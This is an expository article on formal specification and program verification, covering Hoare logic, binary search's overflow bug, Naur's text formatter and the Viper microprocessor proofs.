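# Formal specification and proof: stating what a system should do and proving that it does

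## What a formal specification is and what a proof of it shows

A formal specification is a set of propositions that state what a system must do, written in a language with fixed grammar and meanings. Formal verification means deriving those propositions logically from a description of the system and from assumptions about the programming language, the machine and the surroundings. Engineers use it on processors, compilers, operating-system kernels and cryptographic protocols, usually where a fault would be dangerous or very expensive. A proof can cover every run of a program, including runs nobody has tried, but it guarantees only what the propositions state, and only if the assumptions hold.

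The idea is nearly as old as the stored-program computer. Leroy (2021), in *How can we reason about software?*, credits papers by Alan Turing in 1949, Robert Floyd in 1967 and C. A. R. Hoare in 1969 with starting the field. Floyd attached formulas to the arrows of flowcharts. Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, applied the method to program text, so that the proof of a program splits into separate proofs of its statements. Lamport (2024) recounts in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* that this structure made Hoare's version the standard one.

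The meaning of "specification" is less settled than the logic used in proofs. *Specification Engineering*, by Chechik, Kang and colleagues, reports on a September 2025 seminar where some participants used the word for a description of a program's expected behaviour, while others applied it to nearly every software artefact, including code. The group gave up on a common definition and agreed to discuss the properties a specification can have, such as formality or readability. A proof needs a formal specification, because nobody can derive a statement whose meaning is still open.

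### The logic

A proposition is a sentence that is true or false, such as "7 is greater than 3" or "the buffer never holds more than ten messages". A formal language has a grammar exact enough for a machine to decide whether a string of symbols belongs to the language, and a rule that gives the conditions under which each sentence is true. Many formal languages contain the sentence "0 ≤ y", but none contains "The result should be reasonable".

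An axiom is a proposition accepted without proof. Hoare gave nine for computer arithmetic, beginning with x + y = y + x, and chose them to be true of both the infinite integers of mathematics and the finite sets of nonnegative numbers that computers handle. These axioms don't specify what happens when a sum is too large for the machine, so he offered a choice of further axioms: the operation has no result and the program never completes, the result stays at the maximum, or it wraps around to zero. A proof that uses one of these further axioms holds only for machines that satisfy it. In *Retrospective*, Hoare (2009) compared this work to Euclid's axioms for land measurement. He had wanted axioms strong enough for programmers to rely on but weak enough to suit very different hardware designs.

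An inference rule permits one to derive a new proposition from established ones. For example, one may infer "q" from "p" and "if p then q". A derivation, or formal proof, is a finite list of propositions in which every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. Finding a derivation can take years of thought, but checking one is routine because each line either fits a permitted pattern or does not.

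A set of rules is sound if it never leads from true propositions to a false one. Even a rule that seems obvious can be unsound. The assignment x := f stores the value of the expression f in the variable x. A rule that x = f always holds afterwards would be unsound, because applying it to x := x + 1 gives x = x + 1, which no number satisfies. Hoare's axiom for assignment avoids this problem by working backwards. It requires whatever is to be true of x after the assignment to be true of f before it.

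Every case of verification has the same shape. Write A for the base assumptions (the logical axioms, the meaning of the programming language, claims about hardware, users and attackers), S for the description of the system and P for the specification. The claim is then

A, S ⊢ P

which reads "P is derivable from A and S". The result is conditional. If some part of A is false of the actual machine, the derivation remains flawless and P may be false all the same. If A contradicts itself, every P whatever is derivable, the absurd ones included.

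### Preconditions, postconditions and the absolute value

For a single program, the proposition to prove is usually a Hoare triple, {P} C {Q}, where C is the program. P now stands for only part of the specification, the precondition, which must hold before C runs. Q is the postcondition, which must hold when C finishes. The triple is true if Q holds at the end of every run of C that starts with P true and finishes. Hoare himself put the braces around the program, as in P {C} Q.

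Koenig and Leino's *Getting Started with Dafny* teaches specification in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, using a function that computes the absolute value of an integer x: if x < 0 then y := −x, otherwise y := x. Their first postcondition is 0 ≤ y, which means the result is not negative. Dafny proves that the function satisfies it, but a program that ignores x and always returns 0, or always returns 17, would satisfy it too. The postcondition is also too weak for code that calls the function on 3 and needs the answer to be 3. Dafny checks the calling code using only the function's postcondition, not its body, and 0 ≤ y does not imply that y is 3.

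A stronger postcondition, which I shall call Q, removes the impostors:

0 ≤ y, and (y = x or y = −x)

For x = 3 the answer 0 now fails, since 0 is neither 3 nor −3, and for every x exactly one y passes.

The proof handles each branch separately. For y := −x, the assignment axiom puts −x in place of y in Q, so 0 ≤ −x and (−x = x or −x = −x) must hold beforehand. The part in brackets is always true, and 0 ≤ −x follows from x < 0, the condition for entering this branch. Hoare's rule of consequence allows a stronger precondition to replace a weaker one, which gives {x < 0} y := −x {Q}. The same reasoning gives {0 ≤ x} y := x {Q} for the other branch. A rule for conditionals, absent from the 1969 paper but standard in later versions of the logic, combines the two into {true} C {Q}. The precondition "true" means that the input can be any integer, so this short proof covers infinitely many inputs.

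Preconditions can hide a failure too. In an exercise in the Dafny guide, the student looks for a precondition under which the program y := x + 2 satisfies the postconditions for absolute value. The answer is x = −1, the only input for which x + 2 is correct. For y := x + 1, the input would have to be −½, so the verifier accepts the program only with a precondition that no integer satisfies, which makes the program unusable.

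### Safety and liveness

Proving a Hoare triple does not show that the program finishes. Hoare's own example divides x by y through repeated subtraction. It sets the remainder r to x and the quotient q to 0, then, as long as y ≤ r, subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. Using a loop invariant (a proposition that stays true on every pass), he proved in twelve lines that x = r + y × q and r < y on completion. His precondition was "true", so y can be 0. In that case the loop subtracts 0 forever, and the triple is still true because the program never reaches an end at which the postcondition could fail. Hoare acknowledged this and called the property, now usually known as partial correctness, necessary but not sufficient for correctness.

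Most programs made of several processes that run at once are not meant to stop, so they should not be required to terminate. In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) replaced partial correctness and termination with a more general pair of properties. A safety property states that something will not happen, and a liveness property states that something must happen. In his main example, a producer puts messages into a buffer that can hold b of them, and a consumer takes them out. One safety property is that the buffer always holds between 0 and b messages, which is true even if the producer never sends anything. A liveness property would be that every message eventually reaches the consumer. Proving liveness requires an extra assumption about scheduling, because Lamport's safety proof allows executions in which only one process ever runs, and a liveness proof has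 to exclude them.

In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) showed that every property of this kind is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so a specification that includes only one of the two is often incomplete. A finite record of a run can reveal a safety violation but never a liveness violation, because the required event may still happen later.

### Ways of checking

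The oldest way to prove that a program meets its specification is by hand. Lamport distinguishes formal proofs, which are detailed enough for a computer to check, from informal ones, which are rigorous enough to convince "an intelligent, skeptical human". Hand proofs are nearly always informal because writing a formal one takes so much work. Hoare's formal proof of a program that fits on one line took twelve lines, and he called it "excessively tedious". Anyone who relies on a hand proof has to trust that its author and readers were careful, and they may all miss the same gap.

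In a proof assistant such as Lean, Isabelle or Rocq, a person or a language model writes the proof as text that a program can check, often using search procedures to fill in routine steps. A small component called the kernel checks every inference and rejects invalid steps, so a fault in the search procedures does little harm. The user must still trust the kernel, the software and hardware that run it, the axioms, and the definitions that give the theorem its meaning. Writing such a proof is laborious because someone or something has to supply the whole argument.

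Automatic solvers do most of the work of proving. Dafny uses a tool called Boogie to translate a program and its annotations into logical formulas, then passes them to Z3, a solver that looks for a case in which the claim would be false. If Z3 establishes that no such case exists, the claim holds. The programmer doesn't write the proof but often supplies a loop invariant or other hint. The user has to trust the translation and the solver, which together contain far more code than a proof assistant's kernel, unless the solver also outputs a derivation that a small checker can verify. The Dafny guide warns that when a proof attempt fails, the code may violate the specification, or the tool may simply not have found the proof.

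A model checker tests every state that a model of the system can reach against the property. When it finds a violation, it can usually output the steps that lead there, so it is popular for finding errors. Exhaustive search needs a finite number of states, or a way to group infinitely many into a few. Lamport points out that most algorithms have infinitely many states, because a bound would only clutter the description. Engineers therefore often check a smaller instance, such as one with three processes and a buffer of two. They must trust that the checker is correct and that the model matches the real system, and hope that the full-size system has no fault that the small one lacks.

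### Verification, validation and testing

All four methods serve verification, which shows that the specification follows from the base assumptions and the description of the system. Validation checks that the specification expresses what people wanted. In 1984 the software engineer Barry Boehm summarised verification as the question "Am I building the product right?" and validation as "Am I building the right product?" NASA's software handbook likewise describes validation as making sure that engineers have defined the right behaviours. For example, suppose a program is meant to compute an absolute value, but its specification requires only 0 ≤ y. Proving that "always return 0" satisfies this specification is correct verification. Noticing that the specification describes the absolute value poorly is validation, and no proof of the program can do this, because the intention is not part of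 the formal text. The difference between the intention and the formal text is the specification gap.

Logic can help a little here, because one can prove consequences of the specification itself, for example that Q admits exactly one answer for each x. A person still has to judge whether those consequences are welcome. Chechik and colleagues write that little is understood about what makes a specification correct or how to validate it against a user's intent. The talks they collect suggest how much effort validation takes. Pamela Zave of Princeton, for example, reported that 62 percent of the code in her formal model of network architecture is there strictly for validation. Shahar Maoz and Ilia Shevrin gave 181 people comprehension tasks drawn from 59 logical formulas. Removing negation signs and using fewer operators were among the changes that helped most, which is some evidence that even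 short formulas confuse readers.

Verification offers a priori correctness, meaning that reasoning shows, before any run takes place, that every run the specification covers will be correct if the base assumptions hold. Hoare opened his paper by claiming that all the consequences of executing a program can, in principle, be deduced from its text. Philosophers and engineers later disputed whether this can be true of a physical machine, and the argument came to a head over the Viper microprocessor. Testing checks only a sample of runs. Hoare described the programmer of 1969 as trying a fair variety of cases, seeing them work, and coming to believe that the program will always work.

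A program that computes absolute values can be wrong for a single input. Many computers store integers in 32 bits, from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. The lowest number has no positive counterpart in that range, and with wrap-around arithmetic its negation is itself, so the program returns a negative result. A million random tests have about one chance in 4,300 of including that input. An ordinary computer can find the error by trying all 4.3 billion inputs, but a function of two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ pairs of inputs, too many to try. With several processes, the possible orderings of their steps multiply as well, which is why Lamport called exhaustive testing of such programs impossible.

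The earlier proof did cover every integer, but it assumed that integers have no upper or lower limit, as they do in Dafny, and the 32-bit machine breaks that assumption. A test on the real machine can catch such a mismatch because it uses the actual compiler and chip rather than assumptions about them.

### Where a verified system can still fail

A verified system can fail in three places: the statement, the assumptions and the inference. The statement fails when it permits behaviour that nobody wanted, as 0 ≤ y does, or forbids behaviour that somebody needs. An assumption fails when the machine, a user or an attacker does something that the assumption rules out. The inference fails when the proof contains an invalid step that was missed by a human referee or by a checking program with a soundness bug, which lets the program accept a false statement.

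Careful reading can catch a wrong statement, but a better proof-checking kernel can't, and neither can correct a wrong model of the hardware. Some assumptions can themselves be proved. Hoare proposed proving the compiler and the hardware circuits correct as well, which would turn two large assumptions into theorems and leave confidence "limited only by the reliability of the electronics". Even then, some account of how the circuits behave would have to be assumed without proof. His proposal also depended on being able to describe the user's intentions rigorously.

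## Binary search and Naur's text formatter: two programs proved by hand

Binary search looks up a value in a sorted array. It compares the value with the middle element, discards the half of the array that cannot contain it, and repeats this on the rest. The program fits in about ten lines, but programmers often get it wrong. Jon Bentley used to ask new doctoral students at Carnegie Mellon University to write one, and most of their versions were broken, as Bloch recalled in *Extra, Extra* (2006). Bentley dates the first published binary search to 1946 and the first that works for arrays of every size to 1962. A quiz on the Communications of the ACM website takes readers through a series of versions, and all the earlier ones are wrong.

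Joshua Bloch wrote the version in Java's standard library. In simplified form, for an array a with n elements numbered from 0 to n − 1, it runs as follows:

```
low := 0;  high := n − 1
while low ≤ high do
    mid := (low + high) / 2, rounded down
    if a[mid] < x then low := mid + 1
    else if a[mid] > x then high := mid − 1
    else return mid
return "absent"
```

### Stating what the search must do

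The intention is to find out where x is in the array, if it is there at all. The precondition is that the array is sorted:

a[0] ≤ a[1] ≤ … ≤ a[n − 1]

If a caller passes an unsorted array, the program may report "absent" for a value that is present. It does not check the order first because that would mean reading every element, which takes longer than searching from one end.

A natural postcondition has two cases. Either the program returns an index m between 0 and n − 1 with a[m] = x, or it returns "absent" and no element of the array equals x. Published specifications of search programs often took this form, and Gerhart (1976), in *Development of a Methodology for Classifying Software Errors*, showed that incorrect programs could satisfy them. Her report includes a paper written with Lawrence Yelowitz that collects errors from published specifications and proofs. One program that satisfies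 the postcondition writes x into a[0] and returns 0. Another sets n to zero and returns "absent". Requiring a, n and x to end with their initial values excludes both programs.

Gerhart and Yelowitz recommended looking for the shortest program that satisfies a specification, which they called the absurd program test. In her doctoral thesis, Gerhart had proved a program for magic squares correct against a specification that omitted the requirement to use each number from 1 to N² exactly once, so a square filled with zeros satisfied it. She and Yelowitz passed on a story about a professor who set the same incomplete specification as an exercise. One student submitted a program that fills the square with zeros, and the professor was furious but could not say that it broke the specification.

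The improved postcondition for binary search still allows the program to return any position of x if x occurs several times. If a caller needs the first position, the specification has to require it.

### A proof by loop invariant

The number of passes a loop makes depends on the input, so we can't prove the loop correct by following them one at a time. The proof instead uses a loop invariant. In Hoare's rule for loops, this is a proposition I such that, if I and the loop's condition both hold before a pass, I holds again after it. If I is also true when the loop begins, it is true after every pass. When the loop ends, I is true and the loop's condition is false, which together should give the postcondition.

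For binary search the invariant is:

if a[j] = x for any index j, then low ≤ j ≤ high

A second invariant, 0 ≤ low and high ≤ n − 1, keeps the search within the array. Under the first invariant, x may be absent from the array, but if it is present, the program has not yet excluded it from the search.

At the start, low is 0 and high is n − 1. Every index lies between them, so the invariant holds. It also holds for the empty array, where high is −1 and there are no indices.

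Suppose the invariant holds at the start of a step and low ≤ high. The average of low and high lies between them, and rounding it down cannot take it below low, which is a whole number. So low ≤ mid ≤ high, and a[mid] is an element of the array. If a[mid] < x, then every element up to and including position mid is also less than x, because the array is sorted. Any occurrence of x must therefore be at mid + 1 or later, so setting low to mid + 1 preserves the invariant. The case a[mid] > x is symmetric. The proof uses the precondition that the array is sorted only in these two cases, and anyone who finished the proof without using it would have reason to look for a mistake.

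The program can stop in two ways. If it returns mid, it has just found that a[mid] is neither less than nor greater than x, so a[mid] = x. If the loop ends because low > high, no index lies between low and high. By the invariant, x is nowhere in the array, so "absent" is the right answer.

The proof must also show that the program stops. The number of positions left to search is high − low + 1. At the start of each pass it is at least 1, and each pass that doesn't return an answer makes it smaller, because mid + 1 is greater than low and mid − 1 is less than high. A whole number cannot keep falling and stay positive, so the loop ends. This quantity is usually called a variant. Turing's 1949 proof already used both an invariant and a variant, for a program that computed factorials by repeated addition. The variant for binary search also gives the running time. Each pass leaves at most half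 of the positions, so an array of 2³⁰ elements, a little over a billion, needs at most 31 passes.

Checking termination can reveal a fault that checking the invariant would miss. Suppose a programmer writes low := mid instead of low := mid + 1. The invariant still holds, since keeping one extra position discards nothing, so any answer the program returns is correct. But when low is 3 and high is 4, mid is 3, and if a[3] < x the program sets low to 3 again and runs forever.

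A search for 20 in the array 3, 8, 12, 19, 25, 31, 40 takes three passes:

| Pass | low | high | mid | a[mid] | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 19 | 19 < 20, so low becomes 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 31 | 31 > 20, so high becomes 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 25 | 25 > 20, so high becomes 3 |

The number of positions left to search falls from 7 to 3, then 1, then 0. Now low is 4 and high is 3, so the program reports that 20 is absent. Bloch's Java version instead returns −(low + 1), here −5, from which a caller can work out that 20 belongs at position 4. Proving that this position is correct requires a stronger invariant, that every element before low is less than x and every element after high is greater.

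### The sum that does not fit

Bentley proved a version of this program correct in his book *Programming Pearls* (1986) and then tested it. Twenty years later Bloch announced that Bentley's version had a bug, and that his own Java version had the same one. The Java bug went unnoticed for about nine years, until it broke someone's program and they reported it to Sun, the company that made Java.

The error is in the calculation of mid. Suppose a program searches part of a very large array, from index 1,200,000,000 to index 1,500,000,000. The sum of low and high is 2,700,000,000, which is above the 32-bit limit of 2,147,483,647. In Java the sum wraps around to −1,594,967,296, and half of that is −797,483,648. Array indexes cannot be negative, so Java stops the program with an error. In C the program reads unrelated memory, with unpredictable results. A search of a whole array of 1.5 billion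 elements goes wrong on the second pass whenever x is greater than the middle element.

The sum can first overflow in a search of 2³⁰ + 1 elements, one more than Bloch stated. The largest possible sum in a search of n elements is (n − 1) + (n − 1), which for n = 2³⁰ is 2,147,483,646 and just fits. Bentley's readers in the 1980s had no arrays near this size, and small test arrays can't expose the fault.

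The proof above has the same flaw. Like the proof for absolute values, it assumed that integers have no size limit. If a program adds two 32-bit integers and then halves the sum, the sum can overflow, and the result may not lie between the two numbers. Bentley's book described the corresponding line as setting m to "the average of l and u", rounded down. That correctly describes what the programmer wants, but it describes what the machine does only if the sum fits in 32 bits, an assumption missing from both the precondition and the proof.

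A verifier that models 32-bit integers would have demanded the missing step. For every addition it raises a proof obligation, and for this one the obligation is

low + high ≤ 2,147,483,647

The available facts are 0 ≤ low ≤ high ≤ n − 1, together with n ≤ 2,147,483,647. They allow a sum almost twice the limit, so the proof attempt fails and the programmer has to do something about it. One remedy is to strengthen the precondition to n ≤ 2³⁰, which makes the old code correct and moves the burden to its callers. The other is to change the code. Bloch's first repair was

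mid := low + (high − low) / 2

With low and high as above, high − low is 300,000,000, half of that is 150,000,000, and mid is 1,350,000,000. No step can overflow, because neither high − low nor the final result is ever more than high.

Such a verifier would also flag the line that returns −(low + 1). If an array had the maximum length a 32-bit integer can express, and x were larger than every element, low + 1 would overflow too. Under Java's wrap-around rule, the overflow happens to produce the right answer, −2,147,483,648. Whether the line is faulty depends on whether the specification forbids overflow or only wrong results.

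Bloch also offered a repair for C, but it was faulty too. It added the two numbers as signed integers, then converted the sum to an unsigned integer, which can hold values up to about 4.3 billion. Four days after his post, a reply entitled *Binary Searches and Mergesorts Still Broken?* (2006) objected that he had missed the underlying problem and left another in C. In 2008 Bloch corrected the repair after Antoine Trux of Nokia pointed out that the C standard leaves the result of a signed overflow undefined. A C compiler doesn't have to wrap the sum around, so converting it afterwards may not give the correct value. The corrected line converts both numbers before adding them.

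Other programmers disputed that binary search was broken. *Broken algorithm, or broken language?* (2006) defended the algorithm, and Factor Language Blog's *Nearly All Binary Searches and Mergesorts are Broken* (2006) blamed languages that expose the machine's arithmetic to the programmer. Their objection holds for languages whose integers grow as large as needed, where Bentley's argument proves the original ten lines correct. But he and Bloch had written for languages with fixed-size integers.

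Bloch concluded that a program must be tested as well as proved correct, but his own example only partly supports this. Bentley had tested his program, and the tests passed because they used arrays of a size that seemed reasonable. A proof about 32-bit integers would have exposed the fault without a billion-element array. Testing still has a role, because somebody has to find out which arithmetic the real machine uses.

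Reading past the end of an array, like overflow, can make a search fail despite its proof. Gerhart and Yelowitz took a linear search, which checks the elements one by one, from a 1975 textbook by McGowan and Kelly. The book used it to argue that careful reasoning is a better guide to correctness than extensive testing. The loop continued while I ≤ N and KEY ≠ TAB(I), where TAB is an array of N elements. If KEY is absent, I eventually reaches N + 1. The first half of the condition is then false, which is logically enough to end the loop. But a PL/I program may evaluate both halves, and it then tries to read TAB(N + 1), which is beyond the end of the array. When Gerhart and Yelowitz ran the program on an IBM mainframe in December 1975, it failed under every PL/I compiler except the optimising one.

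### Naur's formatter and its reviewers

The problems with Peter Naur's text formatter started earlier, in the statement of the task. Naur was one of the pioneers of program proof. *Nomination of Dr. Peter Naur for the ACM Turing Award* (Brinch Hansen, 2002) lists among Naur's contributions "general snapshots", his term for propositions attached to points in a program. In *Programming by action clusters*, Naur (1969) proposed a systematic way of building programs, in which the programmer converts the overall requirements into groups of statements, called action clusters, and assembles the program from them. He used the formatter as an example and gave an informal proof that it met its requirements.

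Naur's text formatter takes a text whose words are separated by blanks (BLANK) or new-line characters (NL) and rearranges it into lines. It may break a line only where the input has a BLANK or an NL, it must fill each line as far as possible, and no line may contain more than MAXPOS characters.

A program for this task collects the letters of a word in a buffer, a small store in memory. When it reads a BLANK or an NL, which marks the end of the word, it prints a blank if the word fits on the current line, or a line break if it doesn't, and then prints the word. Gerhart and Yelowitz list what went wrong with this plan in Naur's program.

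The program never prints the last word of its input if no BLANK or NL follows it. Suppose the input is TO BE, with nothing after the final E. The program prints TO when it reads the blank, then puts B and E in the buffer and never prints them. A test would not reveal this fault if the input device ended every text with a new line.

The output can also begin with an unwanted blank or line break, because the program prints a separator before every word, including the first. If the first word is exactly MAXPOS letters long, there is no room for a blank in front of it, so the program starts a new line and leaves an empty one at the top. This fault can be traced to an assertion in Naur's proof that the character before the word in the buffer was a BLANK or an NL and that the program has not yet printed it. The assertion is true from the second word onwards. The first time the program reaches this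 point, it is true only if the text begins with a BLANK or an NL, which the requirements do not guarantee. In the terms used for binary search, the step preserves the invariant, but the start does not establish it.

Naur's program also had no explicit way to stop. The obvious variant is the number of characters still to be read, which falls by one on each pass, but it proves termination only if the program can detect when that number reaches zero.

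Ralph London discussed the formatter in a 1971 conference paper that promoted program proofs as a route to reliable software. He corrected the program and proved that the new version's variable types are consistent, that no buffer position is out of range if no word is too long, that the buffer holds only legal parts of words, and that the words printed on a line are correct. His version stopped when no characters were left, but it still lost the last word. The properties he proved are all true, but they don't include the claim that the program prints every word of the input in order. A program that prints nothing would satisfy his property about printed words.

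Four years later, John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart returned to the example in *Toward a theory of test data selection* (1975), which defended testing at a time when many researchers regarded proof as the only respectable way to establish that a program works. They proved that properly structured tests can demonstrate the absence of errors, and they used Naur's program to show that a proof can miss errors that a well-chosen test finds. According to the blog post *On formalism in specifications* (2016), they found seven errors in the program, from minor to serious.

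Textbooks often credit B. M. Leavenworth, who reviewed Naur's paper in 1970, with finding one of the seven faults, London with three more, and Goodenough and Gerhart with the last three. The total is better supported than this division, since Gerhart and Yelowitz credited London in 1976 with correcting only one error. The count also depends on what one treats as a single fault, and on whether one blames the program or the requirements. Confusion between NL and LF, two names for the new-line character, could be a fault in the program or merely in its presentation. In 1975 Goodenough and Gerhart also corrected their own paper, publishing *Correction to "Toward a theory of test data selection"* because one of its printed programs had missing statement brackets and an extra semicolon.

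### From prose to formal clauses

Goodenough and Gerhart blamed Naur's difficulties partly on the requirements and wrote a longer, more careful version of them. Gerhart and Yelowitz later reported that Goodenough and Gerhart had concluded that the full problem could not be stated in English without some ambiguity or excessive length. In *On Formalism in Specifications*, the French computer scientist Bertrand Meyer (1985) criticised Goodenough and Gerhart's version almost line by line and then wrote a mathematical alternative. He chose their version because it was good, so carelessness could not explain any problems he found with its use of natural language.

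Meyer sorted the defects under seven headings, the "seven sins of the specifier", and found six of them in the text. In *The Formal Picnic approach to requirements*, Meyer (2018) recalled that the 1985 paper attracted attention partly because of this list. Meyer (1985) defined silence as a feature of the problem that no part of the text covers. For example, the revised requirements used the notion of a line long before they explained it, and they explained it only in passing. Overspecification is the opposite fault, in which the text describes a feature of a possible solution. Goodenough and Gerhart, for example, specified how the program should handle a special end-of-text character, which only some computers of the time used.

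He also said the text contradicted itself, because it called the input a stream of characters in one place and a sequence of words in another. A reader of the 2016 blog post objected that a sequence of characters can be viewed as a sequence of words. That is true, but the two descriptions carry different information. "TO BE" with one blank and "TO  BE" with two are different sequences of characters but the same sequence of words. If the input is characters, somebody must still decide whether two blanks in a row should have any effect. In his proof, London calls each word "possibly null", so for him an empty word could stand between the two blanks.

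Meyer's formal specification uses sets and relations to define which outputs are acceptable for each input, without prescribing how a program should find them. A simplified specification in this style, for an input i and an output o, has four clauses. A break character is a BLANK or an NL, and words(s) is the list, in order, of the maximal runs of other characters in s.

- words(o) = words(i).
- Exactly one break character stands between neighbouring words of o, and none stands before the first word or after the last.
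- No line of o has more than MAXPOS characters.
- Wherever o has an NL, the line before it, a blank and the next word would together have more than MAXPOS characters.

Losing the last word now violates the first clause, because a run of letters counts as a word whether or not a break character follows it. The unwanted blank at the beginning violates the second clause. Naur's rule about where line breaks may occur no longer needs its own clause, since a break inside a word would change the list of words. The fourth clause expresses "filled as far as possible".

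That phrase needs careful translation, because requiring o to have as few lines as possible is different from requiring each line in turn to be filled as far as possible. With MAXPOS equal to 10 and the input ONE TWO SIX, the first version accepts both ONE TWO followed by SIX and ONE followed by TWO SIX. Both outputs have two lines, but only ONE TWO followed by SIX fits as many words as possible on the first line. The specifier can see the difference between the two versions in formal notation, but cannot tell from the notation which one the customer had in mind.

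The four clauses cannot all hold if the input contains a word longer than MAXPOS. Goodenough and Gerhart had provided for this by requiring the output to correspond to the input up to the point of an error, but they did not define that point. It could be the last acceptable letter or the end of the last acceptable word.

Let MAXPOS be 10 again and let the input be THE EXTRAORDINARY CAT. The word EXTRAORDINARY has 13 letters, and the trouble becomes apparent at its eleventh, the second A, which is character number 15 of the input. Call that position k. Write i[1..m] for the first m characters of i, and Format(i, o) for the four clauses taken together. If the point of the error is the last acceptable letter, the requirement is

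Format(i[1..k − 1], o)

and the output is THE on one line and EXTRAORDIN on the next. If it is the end of the last acceptable word, the requirement is

Format(i[1..k − MAXPOS − 1], o)

and the output is THE. "Up to" might also include the offending letter, which gives Format(i[1..k], o). No output satisfies that, because an eleven-letter run does not fit on a line of ten, so this reading can be ruled out by logic alone. Logic cannot choose between the other two. Somebody who wants to locate the error in the text may prefer to see the fragment, and somebody who sends the output straight to a printer may not. Each choice also leads to a different program, since the first has to print a half-finished buffer and the second has to throw it away.

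Meyer mainly valued formal notation because it makes specifiers ask questions they would not otherwise have asked. After writing the formal version, he used what he had learnt to write a new, shorter description in English. He recommended keeping such descriptions brief and leaving special cases to the mathematics. Another reader of the blog post objected that many people will ignore the mathematics and work from the English, ambiguities included, and that the two may disagree. He proposed a formal specification readable enough to stand alone, though he added that most published examples were not.

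Formal clauses also contain words that need defining. Naur could take the meaning of "character" for granted in 1969. Computer Things' *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* describes a collection of proved programs that pad a text to a given length, and cites an article arguing that most of them have bugs. For instance, the program proved in Lean adds too little padding before a Hebrew letter with several marks attached, because Unicode, the standard for encoding text, represents the letter and its marks as several characters, while a reader sees only one.

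### What hand proofs do well, and what their readers miss

Hand proofs are still useful. Gerhart and Yelowitz judged most of the programs in their collection to be well designed and substantially correct, with minor, easily repaired faults. The proof of binary search explains why the program works, which no number of successful tests does, and it shows exactly where the program needs the array to be sorted. Writing a proof by hand can also expose a bad specification. Gerhart and Yelowitz examined a prime-number test that had been used to demonstrate an automatic verifier. The test's specification was so weak that the proof never needed the condition on the input. They thought someone doing the proof by hand would probably notice this, whereas a machine proof that nobody inspected carefully might not reveal it.

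Yet referees and readers passed these proofs, even though most of the errors, Gerhart and Yelowitz wrote, could have been found with everyday programming knowledge. One reason is that authors concentrate on the interesting part of a proof and treat the beginning and end of a run as obvious. Of the four proved programs in Gerhart and Yelowitz's collection, three had errors connected with termination and the fourth had one connected with initialisation. William Wulf's program for listing prime numbers had a proof based on a well-known algorithm, but one routine returned the position of the smallest remaining number instead of the number itself. The position of 2 was 0, so the program crossed out multiples in steps of 0 and never finished. Working through the first pass by hand was enough to expose the error, although Gerhart and Yelowitz had been told beforehand that there was one.

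A reader who checks a proof line by line is also unlikely to notice what is missing from it. London's lemmas would have passed any amount of such checking. To find an omission, the reader has to set the proof aside and ask what the program is for, and whether the proved properties add up to that. Shared assumptions are even harder to notice. Bentley's readers knew that computers have a largest integer, but like him they read "average" without considering that the sum might exceed it.

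Mathematicians' published proofs can be wrong too. Gerhart and Yelowitz repeat an anecdote about some statements in algebraic number theory for which three independent proofs had appeared in print before somebody published a counterexample. They endorsed the view that a proof needs a consensus of experts behind it, which critics soon used to argue against program verification altogether. Gerhart and Yelowitz made the more modest recommendation to test programs as well as prove them, check the boundaries most carefully, and give the specification to a critical, independent reader who knows nothing about the problem. In a later paper on intuition in software development, Naur concluded that programmers' experience and integrity matter more than their methods.

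A proof assistant would have rejected Naur's assertion about the preceding character, because no step proves that it holds at the start. It would have accepted London's lemmas, which were true, and it would have accepted Bentley's argument if the user had modelled the machine's numbers as unbounded integers.

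## The Viper microprocessor and the dispute over proving machines correct

Bentley's proof of binary search rested on an unstated assumption about the machine's arithmetic. In the 1980s a British defence laboratory, the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE) at Malvern, tried to build a processor that programmers could use without making such assumptions. RSRE researchers John Cullyer, John Kershaw and Clive Pygott designed Viper, the Verifiable Integrated Processor for Enhanced Reliability, for uses such as civil aviation and nuclear power stations. They planned to specify the processor mathematically and prove that its circuit met the specification.

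Viper's designers kept it simple so that proving it correct would be feasible. It had few instructions and no interrupts (signals that make a processor leave its current task). It stopped whenever it detected an error, such as an illegal instruction or a sum too large for 32 bits.

### Four descriptions of one processor

According to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), a direct proof from the instruction set down to the logic gates was not feasible with the methods of the time. The designers therefore used four descriptions and planned to prove that each correctly implemented the one above it.

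- The top-level specification gives the effect of a single instruction. It is a function that takes the contents of the memory, registers and flags before the instruction and returns their contents afterwards.
- The major-state machine divides each instruction into phases, such as fetching it from memory or doing arithmetic.
- The block model describes the main components, such as the instruction decoder and the arithmetic unit, and the connections between them.
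- The gate-level design is detailed enough to control the equipment that makes the masks for the chip.

RSRE hired the University of Cambridge to check the upper levels with HOL, a proof assistant developed there, and Avra Cohn did the work. NASA later commissioned an outside review, which Brock and Hunt (1991), in *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor*, published after interviewing both teams. They found the links in this state:

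| Link | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Top level to major-state machine | Hand proof by Cullyer, then HOL proof by Cohn | Hand proof invalid, HOL proof complete for a corrected description |
| Top level to block model | HOL analysis by Cohn | Effect of every instruction derived, but no proof that it matches the top level |
| Block model to gates | Simulation by RSRE | No proof that the simulations covered every case |

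Cullyer's proof took three weeks with pencil and paper, while Cohn's took six months and more than a million elementary inferences because HOL requires every step to be explicit. She reported it in *A Proof of Correctness of the Viper Microprocessor* (1987). While working on the proof, she discovered that the major-state description was wrong. For example, it tested whether an instruction was legal by examining the previous instruction instead of the one just fetched. The two descriptions were therefore not equivalent, and Cullyer's hand proof had reached a false conclusion. The chips did not have this fault, because the major-state machine was only an aid to the proof and nobody built the circuit from it.

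Despite its length, the finished HOL proof covers only the order of events inside the processor, not the computation. Both descriptions use the same expression for the arithmetic unit, so the proof doesn't depend on what that unit does. Cohn wrote in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* (1989) that nobody could usefully call Viper verified on the basis of this proof alone.

The block model does deal with arithmetic. RSRE supplied it partly as logical functions and partly as a drawing, and Cohn had to guess some of the connections from the names of the lines. In her first attempt she swapped two names and deduced plausible-looking results from the wrong description. She noticed the mistake only later, during an unsystematic inspection.

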